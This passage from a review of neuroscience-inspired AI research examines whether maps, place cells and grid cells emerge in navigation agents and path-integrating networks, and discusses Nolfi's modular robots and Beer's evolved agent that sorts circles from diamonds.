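Bono and colleagues explain in more detail why training would favour the easier solution. Suppose an agent walks around a room, sees an obstacle in the middle, and later has to avoid it. It can react to the obstacle when it comes into view, or consult a stored map. To react, the network needs to keep the information for only one step. To learn to use a map, the training signal must pass back through all the steps since the agent first saw the obstacle, and such signals tend to fade. If both solutions work, training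 will therefore find the reactive one first. A blind agent can't see the obstacle coming, so it has to rely on a map.

They used this argument to train a sighted agent. At regular points on its path, they gave its memory to a blind helper, which had to reach places 3 to 5 m away, and adjusted the sighted agent's weights so that the helper succeeded more often. On a real robot, the resulting agent reached 9 of 11 goals. An agent trained on the same short trips without the helper reached 8, and one trained only by reward reached 5. The method clearly outperformed ordinary reward training. The blind helper itself made little difference to the number of goals reached, but the robot took more direct paths with this training.

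The part of the argument about fading signals does not apply to a genetic algorithm, which sends no signal back through time. Evolution can still converge on a reactive solution. In *Visuospatial Navigation without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2024) used an evolutionary method to train sighted agents to find a hidden goal in a square arena with four distinguishable walls. Their networks had no recurrent connections, although researchers often assume that this task requires a map.

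The agents found the goal reliably even when they could sense which wall lay in each direction but not its distance. Some walked in straight lines and turned sharply whenever two neighbouring corners appeared at particular angles. Others moved in loops that drifted towards the goal. Agents that could also sense distance took almost perfectly direct paths. These results show that sight can make a map unnecessary, but not whether agents with a recurrent memory would have left that memory unused.

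Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) came closer to testing the conjecture in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* by varying how much visual information a recurrent agent received. Their agents had to find an invisible reward in a virtual maze. With rich visual input, an LSTM agent succeeded 93% of the time, and its hidden units did not resemble place cells. This fits the conjecture, although a network can store a map without such units.

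When Lin and colleagues reduced the input to 16 visual features that were rarely active, the LSTM agent's success rate fell to 56%. Only an agent with a hand-designed memory, which passed each input along a fixed chain of units, did well (86%) and developed units like place cells. Making the easy solution harder to use was therefore not enough to make a generic memory solve the task. Longer training might have helped, since Lin and colleagues stopped at 350 million frames, while Wijmans and colleagues trained for about two billion steps. The maze also stayed the same from trip to trip, as in the single-house experiment.

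Other evidence comes from recurrent agents that had to learn each 10-by-10 maze anew while seeing only a 3-by-3 patch of it. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained these agents and described their routes as ridges on a grid, as Li and colleagues later did. The agents reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. Disturbing the parts of the hidden state most closely related to the route doubled the length of their paths and halved their success rate. The agents evidently relied on those parts, but the parts could have held a route instead of a map, as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

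*From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports that transformers, which use a record of past inputs instead of updating a recurrent state, can also form spatial structure while they explore. In a new grid world, the agents' internal states came to be arranged like the places they represented, so this kind of structure does not require recurrence.

Engineers do not rely on maps to emerge by themselves. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that robots trained to turn sensor readings directly into movements have particular difficulty mapping space efficiently. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies foraging agents that "do not yet use structured maps" and suggests trying networks with built-in grid-like representations. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) describes a legged robot with a built-in memory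 arranged as a spatial grid. The robot updates the cells around its estimated position and, as part of its training, reconstructs the maze's layout from what it has stored.

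## How much structure the designer supplies

Most networks get some help from their designers but are not fully pre-wired for space. The table lists six places where designers can supply structure and compares the homing robot with the blind agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained in simulated houses.

| Where structure can enter | Homing robot | Blind agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Nearby walls, light, floor colour, battery level | Exact position and heading relative to the start, position of the goal |
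| Landmarks | A lamp directly over the charger | None visible; walls found by touch |
| Architecture | Five recurrent hidden units with no spatial layout | A general-purpose LSTM with no spatial layout |
| Training target | None | None |
| Reward | Speed and distance from walls, over a life that recharging extends | Progress along the shortest walkable path |
| Variety of environments | One arena | 483 houses |

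Help from the designer counts as pre-wiring only if it is built into the network, its inputs or its training targets. Landmarks, reward and variety affect whether a network benefits from representing space, but they do not determine how it represents space.

By this definition, the homing robot had hardly any pre-wiring. Its designers instead put a lamp over the charger, which reduced the robot's need for a map. The blind agents had one large piece of pre-wiring, a set of exact coordinates.

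The two cases differ in most rows of the table, so comparing them cannot show which kind of help matters for a map. Experiments that change one kind of help at a time are more informative, but many experiments change several at once.

### Ready-made spatial signals

Meliani, Slimani and Khoulji (2026), in *NEAT-NC*, supplied spatial signals directly to an evolved recurrent network. They used NEAT, a genetic algorithm that adds and removes units and connections as well as changing weights. The network had 21 inputs, which they named after brain cells:

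- Nine "border cells" formed a 3-by-3 grid around the agent. Each was 1 if there was an obstacle in its square and 0 otherwise.
- Nine "place cells" formed a similar grid that showed which square contained the goal, if it was in range.
- Two "head-direction cells" gave the sine and cosine of the angle between the agent's heading and the direction of the goal.
- One "speed cell" gave the agent's speed.

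The names "place cells" and "head-direction inputs" are misleading. The "place cells" gave the goal's position relative to the agent rather than the agent's own position. The head-direction inputs gave the direction of the goal at any distance, even through walls. A network could steer towards the goal with a single connection from the sine input to the output that controls turning. It would need memory only if obstacles made this strategy fail.

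The fitness function helped too. It gave 5,000 points for reaching the goal, more for arriving early, and smaller rewards for moving towards it and for entering a chosen area just before it. The table shows how often each method succeeded in three simulated environments.

| Environment | NEAT-NC | Ordinary NEAT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped maze | 93% | 66% | 63% |
| Five moving obstacles | 100% | 47% | 17% |
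| Two moving obstacles | 70% | 23% | 7% |

The other two methods received only eight distance readings, with no information about where the goal was, and their networks had no recurrent connections. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of brain-like inputs from the benefit of knowing the goal's direction or having a memory. Meliani and colleagues describe the recurrent network as a spatial memory of obstacles, but they measured only fitness, path length, computing time and success, none of which shows whether the network stored anything.

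Inputs can also help in less obvious ways, as the cosine-shaped compass response did for the agents that Vickerstaff and Di Paolo evolved.

### A memory with a built-in order

Lin and colleagues helped their agent find an invisible reward mainly through its architecture. The agent's memory consisted of 16 chains of 71 units, one chain for each visual feature. When a feature became active, it switched on the first eight units of its chain, and this block of activity then moved along one unit per step. Unit 20, for example, was active from 13 to 20 steps after the feature appeared. The chains were fixed, and training changed only which visual patterns activated them and how the agent used their activity.

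Such units could come to resemble place cells. Suppose a feature is active only at one doorway, and the agent usually walks the same way from there. Unit 20 will then be active mainly in one stretch of the route, which is its place field. If the agent sometimes takes another route, the field will spread out, and more so for units further along the chain. Lin and colleagues did find broader fields further along the chains.

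The place fields therefore depended on both the built-in chains and what the agent learned. During training, the 16 features became active in increasingly different places. To test whether spatial information affected behaviour, Lin and colleagues shuffled the output weights of 32 units in a trained layer after the chains. Shuffling the units with the most information about location increased the average trip from 1,065 to 2,794 frames. Shuffling those with the least had no effect, but this may be because those units were less active.

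The LSTM agent, which had no place-like units, received the full visual input instead of the 16 rarely active features. A feature that is active in only a few places already has something like a place field before it enters any memory, so the difference between the two agents could come from their inputs, their memories or both. Recordings from an LSTM with the same sparse input would help separate these explanations.

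### Variety of experience

Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, came closer to changing one thing at a time. Their simulated agents moved through a branching maze with 127 locations, one of which contained a reward. A recurrent network received an agent's current location and intended move, and learned to predict the next location and the chance of reward. The agents differed only in how they balanced exploring with heading for the reward, while the network, maze and training target stayed the same.

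Agents that only explored developed internal states arranged much like the maze, with smooth transitions between the states for neighbouring locations. The more often agents pursued the reward, the less organised their states became, because they kept to a few paths. But the agents that only explored, whose states were the best organised, did not reach the reward quickly. Agents that switched to reward-seeking with a probability of about 2.5% to 5% at each exploratory step performed best.

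These agents had a lot of help, since their location was both an input and part of the training target, but they still needed varied experience to form a well-organised map. The homing robot's fitness function rewarded driving fast and keeping away from walls, but gave no extra reward for visiting new parts of the arena.

### What grid cells are

The most disputed claims about spatial structure emerging in trained networks concern grid cells. Unlike a typical place cell, a grid cell is active in many places, which form a pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. Neuroscientists call this pattern hexagonal because six neighbours surround each active spot. They first described grid cells in 2005, in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain area connected to the hippocampus.

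Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but each cell's pattern is shifted by a different amount. An animal has a handful of modules with different spacings.

In a corridor with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, a simple place code needs 12 cells, one for each position. This arrangement needs only seven, split into modules of three and four cells whose patterns repeat every three and every four positions. If the cells in each module are numbered from 0, position 7 activates cell 1 in the smaller module and cell 3 in the larger one. When the animal moves two positions forward, the active cell in each module also shifts forward by two, returning to 0 after the last cell. The active cells are now 0 and 1, a combination that occurs only at position 9.

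Neither module needs the animal's full position to make this update, because the same step always shifts its activity by the same amount. Dorrell and Whittington argue in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) that this is why the cells in a module have shifted copies of one pattern. If the cells only had to encode position, the copies would be wasteful, since two places one repeat of the pattern apart produce the same activity in every cell of the module. They also review experiments in which disrupting grid cells made animals worse at path integration.

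Grid cells may provide coordinates for a metric map, but they do not show where the walls are. The blind agents received such coordinates from the simulator and had to learn where the walls were.

### Grids in networks trained to track position

If grid cells are a good solution to path integration, a network trained on path integration might develop them without being designed to. Two papers reported this in 2018.

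In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 recurrent units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates, given its speed and direction at each step. The training also penalised high activity and large weights. Some units developed repeating patterns, although nothing in the input repeated. Others were active along a wall or in parallel bands. The patterns depended on the shape of the arena. In square arenas, the grids were usually rectangular, whereas the grids of rat grid cells are usually hexagonal in square arenas too.

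Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, used a larger network with an LSTM. The network had to output the activity of simulated place cells instead of two coordinates. DeepMind (2018), where most of the team worked, announced that grid-like units had "spontaneously emerged" in the network.

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) supported the link between grid cells and path integration but criticised two earlier results. They pointed out that Cueva and Wei's grids had the wrong shape, and found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise. That network's activity also usually froze when a simulated animal walked past the edge of the training arena.

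Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons by preventing the activity of hidden units from going negative and by changing the shape of the simulated place cells that the network had to reproduce.

### The shape of the training target

The simplest simulated place cell has a bump of activity around its centre. A "centre-surround" cell also has a ring of negative activity around the bump, which designers make by subtracting a wider bump from a narrower one. If d is the distance from the cell's centre, the target activity is

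exp(−d²/2σ₁²) − a exp(−d²/2σ₂²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths of the two bumps and a is the height of the wider one. With widths of 12 and 24 cm and a = 0.28, the target is 0.72 at the centre and −0.08 at 30 cm. Without the second bump, it would be 0.04 at 30 cm and would keep falling towards zero.

The ring gives the target a characteristic spacing. To reproduce it with as little activity as possible, the hidden units develop wave-like patterns with roughly that spacing. Three such waves at 60° to one another add up to a hexagonal grid, and the theory of Sorscher and colleagues explains why this combination wins when activity cannot be negative. They tested the theory in three kinds of network:

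| Simulated place cells | Negative values allowed in the network? | Pattern in hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bump | Yes | Square grid |
| Bump with a negative ring | Yes | Irregular, with many peaks |
| Bump with a negative ring | No | Hexagonal grid |

All three produced the same results, although one did not perform path integration and only converted place-cell activity into another form. This suggests that the hexagons came from the target rather than from tracking position.

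For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks. Most could track position to within 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m wide. Few developed possible grid cells, even though a network passed the test if just one hidden unit scored above the threshold, and the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before. Grids did not develop in networks trained to output coordinates or simple bumps, but only in those trained on certain targets with a negative ring.

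Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the width of the simulated place cells used as training targets set the spacing of the grid, so the networks did not predict the spacing found in animals. Almost every network developed only one grid module. When the researchers made the simulated place cells more realistic, by giving them different widths and several active areas each, the networks still tracked position but the grids disappeared.

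Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids emerge robustly "precisely when prior theory predicts they should". On this view, networks without grids do not count against the theory, because it had already predicted which targets would not produce them.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that this was a theory of training targets, not of path integration. They also objected that even with targets that should have produced grids, whether grids appeared sometimes depended on the random starting network. The defenders had shown that grids still appeared when the target's width varied from 11 to 13 cm, but the critics tested widths from 8 to 20 cm and found that grids were highly sensitive to them.

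The defenders had also released a network that developed square grids from simple bumps. It relied on dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, in this case half of them at a time. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, the grids disappeared but the network tracked position just as well.

Both sides agree that the training target matters, but they disagree about whether it is a reasonable biological assumption or a way of building the answer into the training. The critics complain that the 2023 theory paper leaves the target out of its highlights and summary, although a short description on its first page calls centre-surround outputs essential. The critics have the stronger case on pre-wiring, because the ring in the target must have a suitable shape, simple bumps fit recorded place cells better, and networks can track position without the ring.

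### What path integration contributes

Path integration still matters after the critics' result, because it accounts for how the grids align. Dorrell and Whittington point out that a centre-surround target alone produces hexagonal grids in two orientations, 30° apart. In animals, all the grids in a module have the same orientation. Networks that must also perform path integration develop this alignment, which fits the idea that a module needs shifted copies of one pattern to update position easily.

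Even if a network develops aligned grid cells, it may not use them for path integration. In the standard recurrent networks that researchers have examined, units with band-like patterns seem to do this instead. Each set of bands tracks movement in one direction, and the grid units combine the bands to produce the required output. Dorrell and Whittington report that such networks can track position without their grid cells. The measured connections between grid cells in the brain fit a different mechanism, in which the grid cells themselves help to update position, so a hidden unit can resemble a brain cell but have a different function.

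Getting several modules has been harder than getting one. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, one of them their own. In both, the training objective gives little extra credit for separating two positions whose activity patterns are already easy to distinguish. It gives more credit for separating positions whose patterns are still hard to tell apart, which combinations of modules do well. Both models also get built-in help from a separate set of recurrent weights for each movement.

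### Predicting the next sensation

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) removed the simulated place cells from the training target. Its network of 2,048 units received partly hidden sensory readings, along with the simulated animal's speed and change of direction, and was trained to predict the complete readings at the next step. Half the units received these inputs directly, and the rest received signals only from other units.

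The network obeyed Dale's law, a rule from neuroscience that each neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them. In the main run, 58 units met the criterion for grid cells and 307 met the one for place cells. Most of the grid-like units were in the half without direct input. During training, the place cells appeared before the grid cells, which is also the order in which they appear in young rats.

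When Wang and colleagues repeated the training with ten random starting networks, the number of place cells was stable, averaging 299 with a standard deviation of 5. The number of grid cells varied much more, averaging 30 with a standard deviation of 19. Lowering the required grid score from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the grid cell count in the main run from 58 to 542, partly by including units whose patterns were distorted near the walls. The researchers used the lower threshold when they tested 1,000 combinations of settings, so that test is better evidence for roughly repeating patterns than for regular hexagons.

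Changing one part of the design at a time showed which help the grids needed:

- Without Dale's law, the number of grid cells among the units without direct input fell from 58 to 3.
- When training could also adjust each unit's threshold, no grid cells met the criterion, but place cells still emerged.
- Without any information about movement, both kinds of cell still emerged, probably because the network could infer movement from successive sensory readings.

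These tests show the role of the sign constraint much more clearly than a single successful network would. The constraint applies to neurons generally, so it is less specific to space than a centre-surround target. But the designers supplied other useful structure by making the sensory readings similar at nearby places, which gave the network a smooth signal to learn from. A real building is less regular, because two sides of a wall can look completely different.

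The network developed only one module. It predicted what a simulated animal would sense along a random path, but did not choose where the animal went. The experiment therefore shows that prediction can produce grid-like and place-like units, but not that an agent would use them to find its way.

### Which details have needed which help

The more specific the spatial detail, the more specific the help has usually been:

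| What appeared | Help in the clearest cases |
|---|---|
| A home vector | A compass with a suitable response curve |
| A rough floor plan | Exact coordinates and hundreds of different houses |
| Units active mainly in one place | Built-in chains with sparse input, or prediction of smoothly varying sensory readings |
| Regular hexagonal grids | A centre-surround target and no negative activity, or prediction with Dale's law and fixed thresholds |
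| Several grid modules | An objective that favours combinations, and separate weights for each movement |

Researchers have found each detail under these conditions, but that doesn't prove every condition is necessary. Most of the 11,000 networks learned to track position because the task required it, but very few arranged that information in hexagons, because many other arrangements worked equally well.

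Schaeffer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about models of the brain. If a task requires a certain quantity, different networks may well represent it, but there is little reason to expect their individual units to match without further constraints. The contour maps of single hidden units in the homing robot are therefore a poor guide to what the task required.

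## The observer's task and the robot's task

A researcher looking for a map in a network first has to decide what to look for, such as position, free space or the size of a falling block. These are an outside observer's categories. The controller only receives sensor readings and sends motor commands, and it may group those readings in ways that match none of the observer's categories.

### Two descriptions of one behaviour

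In *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, Nolfi (1996) borrows Sharkey and Heemskerk's distinction between distal and proximal descriptions of behaviour. A distal description uses an outside observer's terms, such as "approach the object", while a proximal description of the same behaviour specifies which sensor readings lead to which motor commands.

Suppose a robot wanders around a walled arena without hitting anything. In a distal description, it explores the arena and avoids the walls. A proximal description might be:

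- If no sensor is active, drive forward.
- If the sensors on the right are active, turn left.
- If the sensors on the left are active, turn right.

There is nothing about walls or exploring in these rules. If the robot were in a narrow corridor, an observer would say it was following the corridor, and if a cylinder were in its way, the observer would say it was avoiding the cylinder. The distal description also depends on the robot's body and surroundings, so it changes even though the rules stay the same. Conversely, one distal behaviour can require several rules. To approach a cylinder, the robot has to turn left in some positions and right in others.

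The robot's movements also determine which sensor readings it gets next, so some rules may matter a great deal and others may never be used.

A genetic algorithm ranks controllers by a distal result, such as how many objects a robot has cleared away, but it can change only the proximal rules. Selection therefore puts no pressure on the rules to fall into the groups an observer would choose.

### A robot that clears an arena

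Nolfi's test used a Khepera robot with a gripper, in a 60 by 35 cm arena containing five cylinders, each 2.3 cm across. The robot had to find a cylinder, pick it up, carry it to a wall and drop it outside. White paper covered the walls and the cylinders, and from many positions the robot's infrared sensors could not distinguish them.

The network had seven inputs, six from infrared sensors at the front and one from a sensor that detected an object in the gripper. Two of its four outputs drove the wheels, and the other two triggered fixed routines for picking up and releasing an object.

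Nolfi compared five designs. The table's last column shows how many of the ten best controllers, one from each evolutionary run, cleared all five cylinders on the real robot without a mistake such as trying to grasp a wall.

| Design | Evolved numbers | Successful on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors connected directly to outputs | 32 | 1 or 2 of 10 |
| Four hidden units | 52 | 1 or 2 of 10 |
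| Recurrent, with two units fed back as inputs | 60 | 1 or 2 of 10 |
| Two modules, one for an empty gripper and one for a full one | 60 | 1 or 2 of 10 |
| Two competing modules for each output | 128 | 7 of 10 |

In the first modular design, Nolfi divided the task himself. One module controlled the robot while it looked for a cylinder, and the other controlled it while it carried one. In the second, which he called an emergent modular architecture, each output had two modules, each with an output unit and a selector unit. At every step, the module with the more active selector controlled the output. Evolution set all the weights, including those of the selectors, so it also determined when each module took over.

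The controllers evolved in simulation for 1,000 generations. By the end, every design except the simplest performed well in simulation, although the emergent design had improved fastest. The large difference appeared only on the real robot. Nolfi attributes it to the emergent design's modules, which evolution could assign freely. But that design also had more than twice as many evolved numbers as any other, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

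One failure during evolution shows how the designer's task can differ from the one the robot faces. Nolfi wanted the robot to avoid other cylinders while carrying one, but at first no controller evolved that did this. A loaded robot so rarely met a second cylinder that avoiding one hardly affected its score. Having the program put another cylinder in front of the robot each time it picked one up helped more than adding a penalty to the fitness function.

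### What the modules did

Nolfi then found that the evolved modules did not match distal behaviours such as looking for a cylinder, avoiding a wall or releasing an object. One of the most successful robots used one module for its left wheel, one for picking up and one for releasing. Only its right wheel used two modules, and both took part in every phase of the task.

To find out what these two modules did, Nolfi listed the situations the robot's sensors could distinguish. He combined 180 directions to an object, 20 distances, two kinds of object (wall or cylinder) and two gripper states (empty or full). For each of the resulting 14,400 cases, he calculated which module would take control.

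One module took over when an object was within about 30 mm and no more than about 100° to either side of the front. This zone was much larger for walls than for cylinders, and slightly larger when the gripper was empty. The right wheel turned backwards while this module was in control and forwards at almost all other times, so the selectors largely determined the wheel's direction. The modules' own output weights mattered mainly when an object was very close and straight ahead, where the correct response depended on whether the gripper was full.

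Someone looking for distal categories could miss this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a module takes over whenever something is close in front of the robot, and this happens in 30% of steps both while the robot is searching and while it is carrying. An observer who sorted the steps by phase would see no difference between the two and conclude that the module had no particular function. Sorting the same steps by sensor reading would show that the module was in control whenever something was close and never otherwise.

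Nolfi gives two reasons for the mismatch. First, distal behaviours that look like opposites often need the same movements. A robot with an empty gripper should approach cylinders and avoid walls, and a loaded one should do the reverse, but from most positions the robot cannot yet distinguish a wall from a cylinder. Until it can, the best response is the same in both phases, so a network with one module per phase has to evolve that response twice. Second, separate modules for "avoid a wall" and "approach a cylinder" would need a selector that could always distinguish walls from cylinders, which is one of the hardest parts of the task.

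### Modules that arose by duplication

Nolfi's conclusion turned out to depend partly on how the modules arose. In *Emergence of functional modularity in robots* (1998), Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues reported that modules that appeared through genetic duplication could come to match specific behaviours. They then compared the two kinds of network statistically in *Duplication of modules facilitates the evolution of functional specialization* (2000).

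The researchers used the same task, in simulation only. In the new networks, each output began with one module, which a rare mutation could duplicate. The two copies were identical at first but could then change separately. The researchers divided the task into two distal behaviours: finding and picking up a cylinder, and finding a wall and releasing the cylinder. They then tested whether the choice of modules was related to the robot's current behaviour.

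The researchers found a significant relation between modules and distal behaviour in all 10 runs with duplicated modules. With Nolfi's original design, they found one in 5 of 10 runs, and it was strong in only 2 of those. So even the original design did not always produce modules unrelated to distal behaviour. The researchers stress that the relation was never one-to-one, because a module could be mainly involved in one behaviour and still contribute to the other.

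A module can also be significantly related to a distal behaviour without responding to the behaviour itself. In the invented example, the module responds only to nearby objects. If the robot were close to something in 20 of 100 searching steps and 40 of 100 carrying steps, the chi-squared statistic, which measures the strength of such a relation, would be 9.5, above the usual significance threshold of 3.8.

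Calabretta and colleagues traced the ancestors of one successful robot and published its weights, which help settle what its modules responded to. Its left-wheel module duplicated in generation 329. In the next generation, two mutations changed one copy's selector, and which copy controlled the wheel came to depend almost entirely on whether the robot was carrying something. This did not affect its driving, because both copies still sent the same command to the wheel. A generation later, a mutation changed one copy's output and the score rose. After two more changes to the selector, control switched between the copies every time the robot picked up or released a cylinder.

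Let x₃ and x₄ be the readings of two infrared sensors, from 0 to 1, and let g be 1 if the gripper is full and 0 if it is empty. If the weights are printed in the order of the sensors, the difference between the inputs to the two selectors by then was about

0.3 − 0.2x₃ + 5.3x₄ − 10.1g

One copy controls the wheel when this value is positive and the other when it is negative. Whatever the infrared sensors detect, the value is at least 0.1 when the gripper is empty and at most −4.5 when it is full. The gripper sensor alone therefore determines which copy controls the wheel.

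Two generations earlier, the selectors had equal weights from the gripper sensor and differed only in their weights from the two infrared sensors. Control already followed the robot's distal behaviour closely, presumably because the infrared readings tended to differ between the two phases.

The modules in this robot matched the observer's categories because one of the robot's sensors happened to make the same distinction. No single sensor distinguished a wall from a cylinder, so categories based on that difference would have been harder for the modules to match.

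Matching the observer's categories did not make the robots better at the task either. The two kinds of modular network scored about the same, although the researchers note that both were close to the best possible score. They attribute the specialisation to the modules being duplicated first and diverging later. A duplicated module can start to specialise without changing the robot's behaviour, but when two modules differ from the start, switching control between them changes the behaviour, usually for the worse.

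### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

Nolfi's robot had separate modules whose roles he could check. Beer analysed an evolved agent without such modules in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). The agent had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, a task much like the block-catching one that other researchers used to measure R.

The agent moved left or right while an object fell straight down towards it. It sensed the object with seven rays that fanned out over 30°, and each ray gave a stronger signal the closer the object was. The object was either a circle 30 units across or a diamond with sides of 30 units, which made the diamond 42.4 units wide. The agent scored higher the closer it ended up beneath a circle and the further it ended up from a diamond.

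The network had seven sensory neurons, five interneurons that were all connected to one another, and two motor neurons. The state s of each neuron changed according to

τ ds/dt = −s + (weighted signals from other neurons) + (input from its ray, if it has one)

Here τ is the neuron's time constant. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 97.1% on average over 10,000 random trials.

The agent first moved under the object and then swung back and forth beneath it. If the object was a circle, the swings became smaller until the agent stopped, but if it was a diamond, the agent made one large movement away. Beer removed corners from the diamond to test what triggered this movement. A single corner on the left or right was enough to make the agent avoid the object, but the corner pointing down at the agent made very little difference.

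The agent responded mainly to width. When Beer tested it with ellipses, wedges and a flat line, it generally caught those narrower than about 33 units and avoided wider ones. So "catch circles, avoid diamonds" describes what the agent did with the two shapes it had evolved with, but shape would hardly figure in a proximal description.

Even "catch narrow objects" is not quite right, because the agent also caught many objects about 40 units wide. It had never encountered such objects during evolution, so selection had not removed this response. Beer analyzed the agent's movements and predicted that it would also catch objects in two ranges of width, both greater than the diamonds' width. Tests confirmed this for objects about 48 to 54 units wide and, increasingly, for those wider than about 59.

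### How the agent told them apart

Beer made the prediction by treating the network, the body and the falling object as one system. For each point in the agent's view, he calculated how fast the agent would eventually move if an object were held still there. The agent would move towards the object at some points and away from it at others. If the object was in a central region close to the agent, the agent would stop.

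The object kept falling and the agent's neurons responded with a delay, so the agent never had time to settle into these movements. It overshot the object and had to turn back, which produced the swings. When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

A falling circle usually entered the central region as the swings were dying down, and the agent stopped beneath it. For a diamond, the regions that drove the agent away were larger and began higher up, so the agent moved aside before it could settle.

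Width mattered because a wider object touched all of the middle five rays earlier in its fall. If the seven rays are evenly spaced, the middle five cover 10° to either side of straight up. An object of width w directly above the agent touches all five once its height is below w/(2 tan 10°), which is 85 units for a circle and 120 for a diamond. Objects fell 3 units per unit of time, so a diamond reached all five rays about 12 time units earlier than a circle, when the agent was at a different point in its swing.

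Beer also changed circles into diamonds, and diamonds into circles, while they were falling. Whether the agent caught or avoided the object depended on exactly when the change happened. A change at some moments had no effect, but one slightly later could alter the outcome again, so the agent's decision was not stable until it had almost finished carrying it out.

### Looking for the circle in the network

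Beer found no neuron that detected circles or corners, and no combination of interneurons that seemed to represent width. The interneurons were active several times during each trial, for both shapes. The agent's response to a shape also depended on its distance. When Beer held the objects still 75 units away, the agent centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond, but at 50 units it did the opposite.

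The interneurons still affected the agent's behavior. Beer predicted that if one connection between two of them stopped working just as a circle entered the central region, the agent would overshoot and avoid the circle, and it did. The result confirmed Beer's account of how the agent stopped, but Beer argues that it shows only what the connection does, not that it stands for anything.

Beer examined the interneurons' activity directly, without training a probe. A probe might well have identified the shape from the five interneurons, especially late in a trial. By then, though, the sensors alone would have been enough, because a caught circle fills the agent's view and an avoided diamond has left it. It would be more useful to compare the interneurons with the sensors earlier, when the two shapes produce similar readings and the network's state might add information about which one is falling.

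In a published reply, *Making Room for Representation*, Bullock (2003) questioned whether Beer had looked for the right thing, since an agent's internal states might represent things that matter to its own mechanism but would not appear in an observer's description. In this agent, one candidate would be whether the object touched the middle five rays before a certain point in the swing. Bullock also asked whether Beer's methods could detect a representation if there were one, since an analysis written entirely in terms of forces and trajectories might leave out representations no matter what system it described.

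The task may also have been too easy to require a representation. Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, built similar agents and counted an internal state as a representation if it stood in for something else. He found none in a first categorisation task, but agents with no internal state could also do well on that task. After a simple change made the task more "representation-hungry", the agents' internal states did count as representations. Beer's result therefore supports the conclusion that an agent can sort objects into an observer's two categories without an internal state that corresponds to either, but not the broader conclusion that evolved agents do without representations.

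### Whose goals the homing robot's map reflects

Floreano and Mondada wrote that their robot's internal representation "reflects the goals defined by the robot itself". They may have meant that the map follows distinctions made by the robot's sensors, that it keeps only information that helps the robot's score, or that the robot has goals of its own, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

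The evidence clearly supports the claim about sensory distinctions. To an observer, a spot in the arena is the same place whichever way the robot faces, but the contour maps of unit v_h4 changed completely when the robot turned round. The maps of a network with random weights would also depend on the sensors, so this change is not evidence of what evolution contributed.

The claim that the map keeps only what is useful for the task is more interesting, and studies of other agents give it some support. The blind agents' memories held little about detours that no longer helped them reach the goal. Beer's agent responded strongly to the corners that made a diamond wide and hardly at all to the corner facing it. Beer points out that if the agent had evolved to catch both shapes, its network would have had to suppress the differences between the shapes instead of amplifying them.

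However, "only" is too strong. Selection removes a response if it lowers the score, but a harmless one can remain. Beer's agent caught objects about 40 units wide, although doing so had never raised its score. In the duplicated networks of Calabretta and colleagues, a new division of control first appeared without affecting the robot's behaviour.

The evidence from the homing robot is also mixed. The "gate" in v_h4's map opened in the direction from which the robot usually approached the charger, which is consistent with a map shaped by what was useful. But the maps hardly changed with battery level, the one reading that determined whether the robot should approach the charger or avoid it.

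A direct test would be to evolve more robots in the same arena, with the same lamp and battery, but divide each robot's total score by the number of steps it lived, which would remove the advantage of recharging. If maps oriented towards the charger appeared only in robots that benefited from recharging, the scoring would explain them. If they appeared in both groups, the light and the sensors would be the more likely explanation.

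The claim that the robot had its own goals has the least support. The robot behaved differently depending on its battery level, but a thermostat also switches a heater on or off depending on the temperature, and somebody else sets its target. A stronger case would need an internal state that represented being recharged, and evidence that the robot tried other ways to recharge when the usual one failed. When Floreano moved the lamp, the robot did not try the other corners, but this does not rule out a goal, because it had only seconds left and may have had no other way to find the charger.

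"Return to the charger" is a good distal description of what the robot did in its original arena. When the lamp is in another corner, "steer towards the light when the battery is low" predicts its behaviour better. Selection in the original arena did not favour either behaviour over the other.

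## Earning reward without tracking the intended state

The homing robot's high score did not show whether it was heading for the charger or the lamp. Scores are even less reliable for judging whether an agent keeps track of something it cannot sense, such as a running count. In most experiments, nobody knows exactly what an agent has to remember or how well a perfect agent would do. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, used tasks simple enough to work out both.

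### Steering a hidden automaton

Each task is a finite automaton, an imaginary machine that is in one of a few states at any time. When it receives a symbol, a fixed table determines its next state. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is "even" or "odd" depending on the number of 1s so far. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it as it is.

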